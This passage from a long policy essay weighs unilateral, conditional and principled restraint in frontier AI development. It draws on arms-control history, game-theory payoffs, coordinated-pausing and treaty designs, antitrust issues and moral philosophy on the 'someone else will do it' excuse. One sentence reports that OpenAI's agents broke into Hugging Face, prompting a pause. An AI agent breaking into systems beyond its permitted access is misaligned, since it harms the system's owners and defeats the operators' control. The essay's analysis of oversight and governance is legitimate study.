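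Restraint by one company would also show others how much it costs. If a leading lab kept its customers and investors through a six-month pause, other labs would find it harder to claim that they couldn't afford one. This could easily backfire, because a company that paused and then collapsed would deter the others for years.

Finally, a voluntary commitment can give lawmakers something to copy. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The UN General Assembly took up the commitment in a resolution the same year, and by 2025 Italy was proposing that states consider a legally binding version. Sarah Erickson describes this history in an annex to a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026), *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*. She adds that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed the pledge, but that the other major spacefaring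 states have not yet reciprocated. So the norm has hardly spread among the states best able to create debris, although those the debris would harm have been the quickest to adopt it.

### Grace's argument and the self-fulfilling race

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote her 2022 essay because she believed people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She complained that they would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but gave up on slowing AI at the first mention of coordination. She wasn't sure any particular slowdown was a good idea, though her first guess was "probably". She wanted people to be as ambitious about slowing AI as they were about making it safe.

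Grace's main factual claim is that restraint is common. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering have all moved more slowly than they could have, at least partly because of worries about safety or ethics. Technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. The claim that "someone will build it" therefore often assumes strong incentives, and Grace thinks the incentives are weaker than people suppose.

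This is good evidence against the idea that every useful technology gets developed as soon as it can be, but weaker evidence about AI, because few governments have thought their standing in the world depended on strep vaccines or cloning. Grace's list includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but she acknowledges that these weapons may just not be very useful.

She also guesses, while admitting she has little evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. Events since then have partly tested this. By September 2026 several of those leaders were calling for a slowdown, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies that wanted somebody else to impose it. Apparently a lab leader can accept the danger and still not want to go first.

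Grace responds to the fear of losing an AI race by arguing that AI may not be a race, in the sense that going faster may not benefit even a selfish player. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building uses up 1 unit and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table gives one player's expected payoffs.

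| Chance that building ends in disaster | Rival builds: build / hold back | Rival holds back: build / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 / −10 | 9 / 0 |
| 50% | −6 / −10 | −1 / 0 |
| 100% | −11 / −10 | −11 / 0 |

In Grace's example, building is the best choice whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, the best choice is to do the same as the rival, and above 90 per cent it is to hold back regardless. Grace made the payoffs up, and she notes that the loss from extinction would really be far more than ten times the expense of building. If disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, matching the rival becomes the best choice once the chance of disaster reaches about 8 per cent.

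Inside that zone, each side should build if it expects the other to build and hold back otherwise, so the claim that a race is unavoidable can help create one. In September 2026 Axios quoted the US Treasury's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A Chinese official who believes this has one more reason to press on, and doing so would confirm the American prediction. Grace makes a weaker claim, that people reach for the idea of a race even when the incentives don't fit it, and she calls this a mental shortcut that "could really kill us". In Grace (2026), *AI as a Trojan horse race*, she grants that the companies are plainly going fast and say they are racing, but denies that this makes it wise.

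A visible pause could lead a rival to pause too, by changing what it expects the leader to do. But if the rival builds anyway when the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, the leader gets −10 instead of the −6 it would get by building too. A pause has no effect on a rival who thinks disaster is so unlikely that it would build whatever the leader did, so going first works best on a rival who is already worried.

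Grace also argues that going slowly can make sense even if the rival doesn't change course. In one of her models, a player divides its effort between safety and speed, while its opponent puts all its effort into speed. Moving entirely to safety cuts the player's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero, but its safety research is half as useful to the opponent as to itself. With Grace's chosen numbers, which include a 7 per cent chance of doom from unsafe AI, the player should still put all its effort into safety. This result requires the opponent to use the research, and Grace says plausible changes to the inputs can reverse it.

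### Tricks, weakness and determined rivals

A rival may doubt that the gesture is sincere. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration took it for propaganda, partly because he announced it publicly a day after writing to Reagan, and partly because American officials thought the Soviets had just finished the tests they needed. Osgood had recommended public announcements so that world opinion would press the opponent to respond, but publicity can also make a concession look like a stunt. Bidgood and Revill advise telling the rival privately first.

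Their study also departs from Osgood's view of how easy a step should be to undo. According to the Belfer Center's summary, Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, since these are more convincing. An AI pause is very easy to reverse because a company can restart training whenever it likes, which makes the pause safer to try but also easier to dismiss.

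Even a rival who responds to restraint may be waiting to exploit it later. Bidgood cites an objection by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in Osgood's plan ensures that an opponent who was trustworthy over small matters will stay so over large ones, while the temptation to cheat grows with each round. The hostile player in Kydd's model behaves this way, cooperating when the first step requires little sacrifice and exploiting the trust later. A first step that required more sacrifice would expose such a player sooner, but the cautious side would bear the loss. Some rivals may not believe any assurance. After the American renunciation of biological weapons, according to a Russian scholar whom Bidgood and Revill cite, the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

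Bidgood and Revill expect states to reciprocate restraint mainly when there is already some trust, when both sides are at a similar stage in modernising their weapons, and when the first mover links its step to wider negotiations. They base this on only three cases, all American or Soviet. They think nuclear states are less likely to reciprocate now because those states are still modernising their arsenals. By that standard, reciprocation looks even less likely in frontier AI, where no programme is close to levelling off.

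The response can also be slow. In 1991 the Soviet Union answered one American nuclear initiative within seven days, but states didn't sign the convention on biological weapons until nearly two and a half years after America renounced them. A norm that takes that long to form could still be useful if the danger lasts for decades. It would come too late to protect an AI company's lead of only months, and Lifland's proposal that America pause first as a signal to China would need a much quicker response.

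## The case for holding back only if rivals do the same

The appeal of conditional restraint is that if every developer stopped on the same day, nobody would have to hold back alone while waiting for a rival to respond. Its supporters accept most of the objection to acting alone, but they conclude that developers should stop together rather than keep going.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how quickly rivals would catch up if only some countries paused. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else carry on, the next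 developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover all countries, because each important participant adds time.

### What a conditional promise has to contain

Suppose three AI labs each sincerely promise to stop training if the other two do. Each then keeps training while it waits for the others to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which everyone prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. The labs can solve the problem by signing one agreement that takes effect once all three have signed.

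The agreement needs to name its parties and set a trigger, such as a date or a failed safety test. Without a trigger, each lab can keep saying that the time hasn't come. If the agreement leaves out a close follower, it is still open to the objection that restraint leaves the technology to reckless developers, but if it requires too many signatures, any minor developer can block it. It also needs a rule for ending the restraint, so that the pause doesn't collapse when somebody gets impatient or drag on because nobody has the authority to lift it.

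The remaining parts are verification and a penalty for defection, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Let d be the chance that monitors catch a cheat, G what the cheat gains if they don't, and P what it loses if they do. Cheating doesn't pay when d·P is greater than (1 − d)·G, or in other words when

d > G / (G + P)

If the penalty is as large as the gain, monitors have to catch more than half of all cheats. If it is a fine of only a tenth of the gain, they have to catch more than 91 per cent. The gain in frontier AI might be a lasting lead in the most important technology of the century, so an ordinary fine would hardly matter. The formula also assumes that monitors catch the cheat early enough to take the gain away.

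### What the companies and their employees proposed in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI down would probably be good if someone could do it effectively. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Anthropic thinks a lone pause would accomplish much less. It added that a credible pause needs a trigger, a rule for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, but it didn't propose any of these. The Council on Foreign Relations called the idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

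The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* the following month asked for less. They wanted Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,386. An early count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but SpaceXAI's staff were absent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed it the same day, according to the Chinese technology site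 Huxiu (2026).

Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later rather than for a slowdown now. This allowed people who thought it was too early to act to sign, and probably explains much of the support. But signing doesn't commit anyone to stopping under any particular circumstances. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, so survival depended on coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs themselves to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

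In September Amodei offered a plan with three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
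3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, a company holds back on its own when doing so would give up little of its lead, and asks rivals to hold back too when it would give up more. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

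It isn't clear that his second step could provide that much time. If Scher and colleagues are right that China's best company is about six months behind, the democracies could slow down by about six months before that company caught up. To get a year or two, they would have to slow China as well, through an agreement or through the limits on chip exports that Amodei wants to keep. The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough for risks on the scale Amodei describes, and proposes a United Nations process on verification.

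By November Amodei wanted much of this in American law, and he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Such a law would solve the problem of the three waiting labs, at least within the United States, because it would bind all three, so none would have to trust another's promise.

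### Two designs for stopping together

The companies' statements leave most of the details open, but researchers had already worked out some of them. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could reasonably be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

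Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. In the first and weakest, companies pause voluntarily and only public pressure keeps them to it. In the second, they sign a contract with financial penalties, though a company could still decide to carry on and pay. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who runs the tests, warns the other companies and decides when work resumes. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and pauses, with a regulator in charge. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the best compromise between what society needs and what companies might accept, but they wanted legal requirements eventually.

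Alaga and Schuett left the hardest questions open, including how dangerous a model must be to fail a test and which other models count as similar. Companies would have reasons to argue about both. A leader might fake a failure to make its rivals pause, and a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that transparent testing and whistleblowers would discourage such tricks. They also worried that developers would keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ended.

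When OpenAI paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face, its rivals had no duty to pause too. Under coordinated pausing, a comparable test failure would have obliged every participant with a similar model to stop, so OpenAI would not have fallen behind them by being honest about the failure.

Scher and colleagues designed a treaty between states. They think nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so their limits would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, without waiting for a model to fail. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but the ban would rule out new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B,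 two downloadable models released in 2025 that took roughly four or five times the upper limit to train.

To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips. They would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

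An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. If it manages 40 per cent of that in practice, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, which helps explain the figure of 16. But Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could match the capability of the banned run in less than seven months. After a little over four years, an equally capable model would need less than 10²² operations, so its developer could train it without asking permission.

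The treaty would therefore also ban research aimed at making general AI more capable. The authors call the ban unfortunate but necessary. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

| | Alaga and Schuett | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | The agreement takes effect |
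| Parties | Frontier AI companies | States, led by the US and China |
| What stops | Work on the failed model and similar ones | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence |
| Who checks | The public, other companies, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Governments, mainly by tracking chips |
| Penalty | Bad publicity, contractual damages or fines | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other means of disruption |
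| When it ends | The models meet a safety threshold | Researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments would also gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. The authors accept this because they think the AI race is more likely than the treaty to end in tyranny, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is very small will reasonably conclude that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

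The company scheme would be much quicker to set up, but it wouldn't restrain developers who don't join. Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is much weaker now. The treaty deals with outsiders directly, but Scher and colleagues wanted it to halt development before AI could do much AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had sped up. A treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls.

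### Hidden training runs

Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. Drexler expected a similar problem in 1986, when he imagined inspectors searching for intangible software.

Tracking chips is a good answer to part of this. Frontier AI turned out to need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, which makes it more like uranium enrichment than Drexler expected. But governments would have to find the chips companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, even if these are a small share of the total. They don't think voluntary declarations would work either, since each superpower would assume the other was hiding some.

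Monitors would at least have more than one chance. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret project, and the project needs a year to produce anything decisive. Their chance of catching it in time would be about 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²). Those odds are enough to deter a cheat if the penalty is as large as the gain, but far too low if the penalty is only a fine. If better algorithms shortened the project to three months, the chance would fall to 27 per cent. Verification therefore depends on keeping secret projects slow, which is another reason for restricting research.

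A state could also leave the treaty openly. The treaty lets it keep its chips, so it might be able to resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues say that if the chips and their supply chain were destroyed, resuming might take a decade or more, but they prefer to preserve the safe uses of existing AI and rely on enforcement. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might one day consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders did so, the race would resume with less warning than before.

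Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on complex technology. It adds that such verification systems took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement. That seems sensible, though the early measures would give little protection against anyone determined to cheat.

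### Antitrust law and the White House Accord

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint slowdown closely resembles such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that American courts might not accept public benefit as a defence. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that the companies struck an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. They say a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

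Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. According to the Associated Press, they also don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation. On their reading, the law allows a company to pause alone, which Anthropic thinks would accomplish little, but forbids the joint pause that Anthropic says it would probably accept. A court may well decide that applauding an essay doesn't amount to an agreement, but a signed contract to pause would be much easier to challenge.

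Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. Whether they need one depends largely on what they want to discuss. Sharing test methods or accident reports doesn't limit anyone's output, but agreeing on a maximum size for training runs does.

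Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could sign a separate contract with an auditor or industry body, which would pass on warnings so that rivals never made a deal with each other directly. They say they aren't antitrust experts, and if every rival signed the same contract with the same intermediary, a court might treat the contracts as an agreement among the rivals. A law ordering all the companies to slow down would be legally safer. Antitrust is therefore a good reason to involve the government, but a poor excuse for a company not to take the steps it could take alone.

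So far the American government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

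The Accord already has two things a joint pause would need: named parties and the beginnings of verification. It also includes Meta and SpaceX, which had shown less enthusiasm for the July petition. But the commitments cover how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they do it, so the auditors have no agreed limit on pace to check. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. Until it does, a company that breaks its promises risks little beyond embarrassment.

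### Whether "only if everyone does" is an excuse

A company that promises to stop once all its rivals stop can sound responsible and keep making money while it waits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also doubts that outside monitors will achieve much without government penalties, since bank supervisors are effective only because the state can punish banks.

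Suspicious timing doesn't make the argument wrong. A greedy company and a worried one could both correctly say that pausing alone would achieve little. They should differ in how hard they try to get rivals to pause too. A worried company would help build the verification it says it needs, support laws that bind it as well as its rivals, and say in advance what would satisfy it.

Anthropic does fairly well on the first two. It promised in June to research verification, it has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei has proposed legislation that would restrict his own company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also credits him with opposing a federal law that would stop states from going further or weaken companies' liability for harm. Anthropic does badly on the third. It hasn't named the developers that would have to stop, the evidence it would accept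 or how long it would then pause. "At or near the frontier" is vague enough that the company could always find another rival to wait for. It also says that it expects it would pause, which is a prediction it could abandon without breaking a promise.

Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic's attempt to lead the race encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. To that extent, the company adds to the pressure it gives as its reason for not stopping.

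The condition is also stricter than the objection requires. A developer with a six-month lead could spend two months on extra safety work and still be ahead of any reckless rival, though it would lose some revenue and some of its margin for later emergencies. It needs rivals to join in only if its restraint would last longer than its lead. Mowshowitz thinks the labs are massively underinvesting in safety and would benefit from shifting resources to it even if no rival did the same.

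Amodei does make one promise that doesn't mention rivals. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This seems to conflict with the company's warning that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. If that warning is a good reason to continue when the next model looks unsafe, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be a good reason to continue when every model looks unsafe.

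A company could answer most of the charge by publishing an agreement that names the other parties, the trigger and the evidence it would accept, and then signing it first. The agreement would take effect only once the others had signed, so the company would give up none of its lead by going first. Its lawyers might insist that it make the offer to a regulator rather than to its competitors.

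## The case for refusing whatever others do

A person who refuses to take part whatever others do doesn't need a rival to reciprocate or sign anything. The objection that the work will go ahead anyway still applies, but it becomes a moral question about what is wrong with being the one who does it. Politicians often use this objection to excuse arms exports. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

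### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends the utilitarian view that an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. Bernard Williams attacks that view, partly through a hypothetical case about a chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research faster. The chemist is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

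A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and, Williams thinks, would find the answer obvious. His family would gain, and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference that another person's decision comes between George's choice and the result.

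Williams thinks it does make a difference, and gives a second case to show why. A captain in a South American town is about to have twenty Indians shot. He offers to let the others go if a visiting botanist, Jim, shoots one of them. If Jim refuses and the captain tells him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying, because Jim's refusal gives him an opportunity to shoot them but doesn't make him do it.

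Williams's other argument is about integrity, by which he means roughly that people's actions should come from the commitments around which they have built their lives. Opposition to chemical weapons might be such a commitment. A utilitarian treats it as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects George to set it aside whenever doing so would increase total satisfaction. But that depends partly on what other people plan to do, so a sufficiently zealous rival could oblige George to do almost anything. Williams calls the demand that George set his commitment aside "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

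Williams argues that George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so it isn't merely an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests. A critic who dismisses it as squeamishness is assuming the utilitarian view rather than arguing for it.

Williams defends refusal only in some cases. He concludes that the utilitarian is wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He doesn't fully explain the difference, but he suggests it may matter that the people Jim could save are in front of him, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Most potential victims of a dangerous technology are not in front of the people deciding whether to build it, which would make refusal easier to defend on Williams's view. But many people would deny that a death matters less because it is more distant.

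### Glover's weapons scientist

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* comes closer to the utilitarian answer. Glover notes that if a weapons scientist can excuse his work by saying someone else would do it anyway, so can a hired killer or a gas-chamber supervisor at Belsen. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

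He separates the claim that an act makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none, and he rejects most versions of the first. Saving one life matters just as much when millions of others remain in danger, and harm still counts when it is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. Each of the hundred bowls holds a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry.

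Glover's principle of divisibility holds that if a hundred acts together do noticeable harm, each counts for a hundredth of it. The principle applies to harm that comes in degrees, as in a power shortage, but not to an election, where a single vote either changes the winner or doesn't.

A scientist who adds a little to a weapons programme therefore can't excuse himself by saying how little it is. But if he says "if I don't, someone else will", he is claiming to add nothing at all. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The scientist can reply that we should ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs when an equally qualified person would otherwise take them, and that this would make no difference.

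Glover relies on side effects instead. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not do if they were turned down. Refusing on principle may slightly lower colleagues' opinion of weapons work, and it lets the scientist campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to do just enough to avoid being fired has to keep deceiving people, and Glover doubts that the habit would stay confined to work. Small effects can also reinforce each other, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling it.

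Williams had considered effects of this kind and thought they wouldn't change the utilitarian's answer. George isn't a public figure, and other people have probably made up their minds about such weapons. The disagreement may be largely about who is refusing. Glover says that a refusal by somebody like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but most people attract much less attention.

Glover accepts the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway when the side effects are too weak to outweigh it. His example is an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of another job. He does not defend refusing in such cases by using what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come to dominate the world, but not with his help. Glover thinks people who follow this principle may be keeping their hands clean in a way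 that harms someone else. He suspects that it appeals partly because people confuse admiring a person with agreeing about what that person should do. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise the cases where the excuse works.

### Harming people together

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also begins by comparing what happens if somebody acts with what happens if they don't. If a rescuer can save either one person's life or another's arm, and somebody else will certainly save the life, the rescuer should save the arm. By the same test, a scientist whose replacement would do identical work harms nobody by taking the job.

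Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong. Suppose X and Y shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit instead judges the two shots together. X and Y together killed the man, so each acted wrongly.

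He defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Here that group is X and Y. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of his killers.

In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each used to turn a switch a thousand times on his own victim, with each turn making the pain imperceptibly worse. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, although no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to.

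This is a good argument against developers who build the same dangerous thing in parallel. If two companies each build a product that would be enough to cause a disaster, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other, any more than X can by pointing to Y.

Parfit's argument fits George's case less well. George and his rival can't both take the job, so if George accepts, the rival does nothing. George does join a staff who together make weapons, but if replacements are waiting for all of them, the whole staff could resign and the weapons would still get made. Parfit's smallest group would then have to include people who are still only waiting for a job. That seems a strange way to assign blame, so the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is strongest when there is a single post to fill.

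Parfit also warns against treating a tiny chance as zero when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Likewise, if one scientist's refusal had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people, it would save a thousand lives on average. So "my refusal almost certainly won't matter" is a poor excuse for joining in. But the same arithmetic applies to a careful insider who has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the disaster from within.

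### When refusing leaves victims worse off

William MacAskill develops this consequentialist reply in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who considers working for a petrochemical company so that she can give most of her salary to charity. If she turns the job down, somebody else will take it and the company will emit at least as much carbon dioxide. If she takes it, she may cut emissions a little, and the charities will get her money. MacAskill argues that the world's worst-off people, if they understood the situation, would ask her to take the job.

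MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and he used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Hardly anyone thinks he should have quit to avoid complicity. On integrity, MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to fund Karl Marx's research. MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but he argues that people can be mistaken about what their commitments require, and that George might be. If George opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, slowing their development from inside could serve that commitment better than staying away.

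This is a serious reply, especially for anyone who cares mainly about the victims. But Schindler was a very unusual employer, and someone who takes a weapons job and does it well, reasoning that a rival would have done it anyway, has little in common with him.

Being replaceable can also weaken the case for taking a job. Talbot (2017), in *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, argues that when lawyers know someone no less capable would defend their client if they didn't, their reasons for defending the client become extremely weak, but their reasons against are much less affected. A scientist who says that the weapons will exist anyway has to admit that any good the laboratory does will probably happen anyway too, which may leave little reason to work there besides the salary.

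Even MacAskill makes exceptions for what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. His later *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) is more cautious still, concluding that pursuing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had already stepped back from its earlier emphasis on replacement.

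### Who would really do it instead

Williams stipulates that the zealous rival will certainly get George's job, but replacement is rarely that certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each qualified chemist independently has an even chance of refusing. George's refusal then leaves the post empty one time in four if there are three such chemists, including him, but only about once in half a million if there are twenty. The excuse that someone else would do the work is therefore much weaker for a scientist with a rare skill.

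The rival will also need another job if George takes this one. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement, because each decision sets off a chain of replacements. The rival might join another weapons laboratory, and then George's acceptance would not have kept him out of the field. He might instead take a job making dyes. George can't know which will happen, and what he has heard about the man's zeal comes from someone who wants him to accept.

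Refusing to sell may prevent some harm even if another seller steps in. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen argues that arms sales to oppressive regimes often leave the victims worse off than they would have been without the sale. One seller's weapons may only replace another's, but he thinks a sale can also add what he calls expressed harm.

Everyone can also use the excuse at once. If twenty chemists could fill the post, each can say that one of the other nineteen would take it. They may all be right, but only because enough of them are willing, so each willing chemist helps make the excuse true for the rest. That is a good reason to distrust the excuse as a general rule, but it doesn't answer Glover, because one chemist who refuses still leaves nineteen others. The chemists would have to refuse together, which leads back to conditional restraint.

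People are also likely to accept the excuse too readily when it suits them. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested in a series of experiments whether people use it to justify selfish choices. The results suggest that a clear social norm against the selfish act can make people use the excuse less. If so, public refusals may do some good by helping to create such a norm, which is close to Glover's point about the standing of weapons work. Observers may also judge replaceable people less harshly. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose a model in which people hold somebody more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace.

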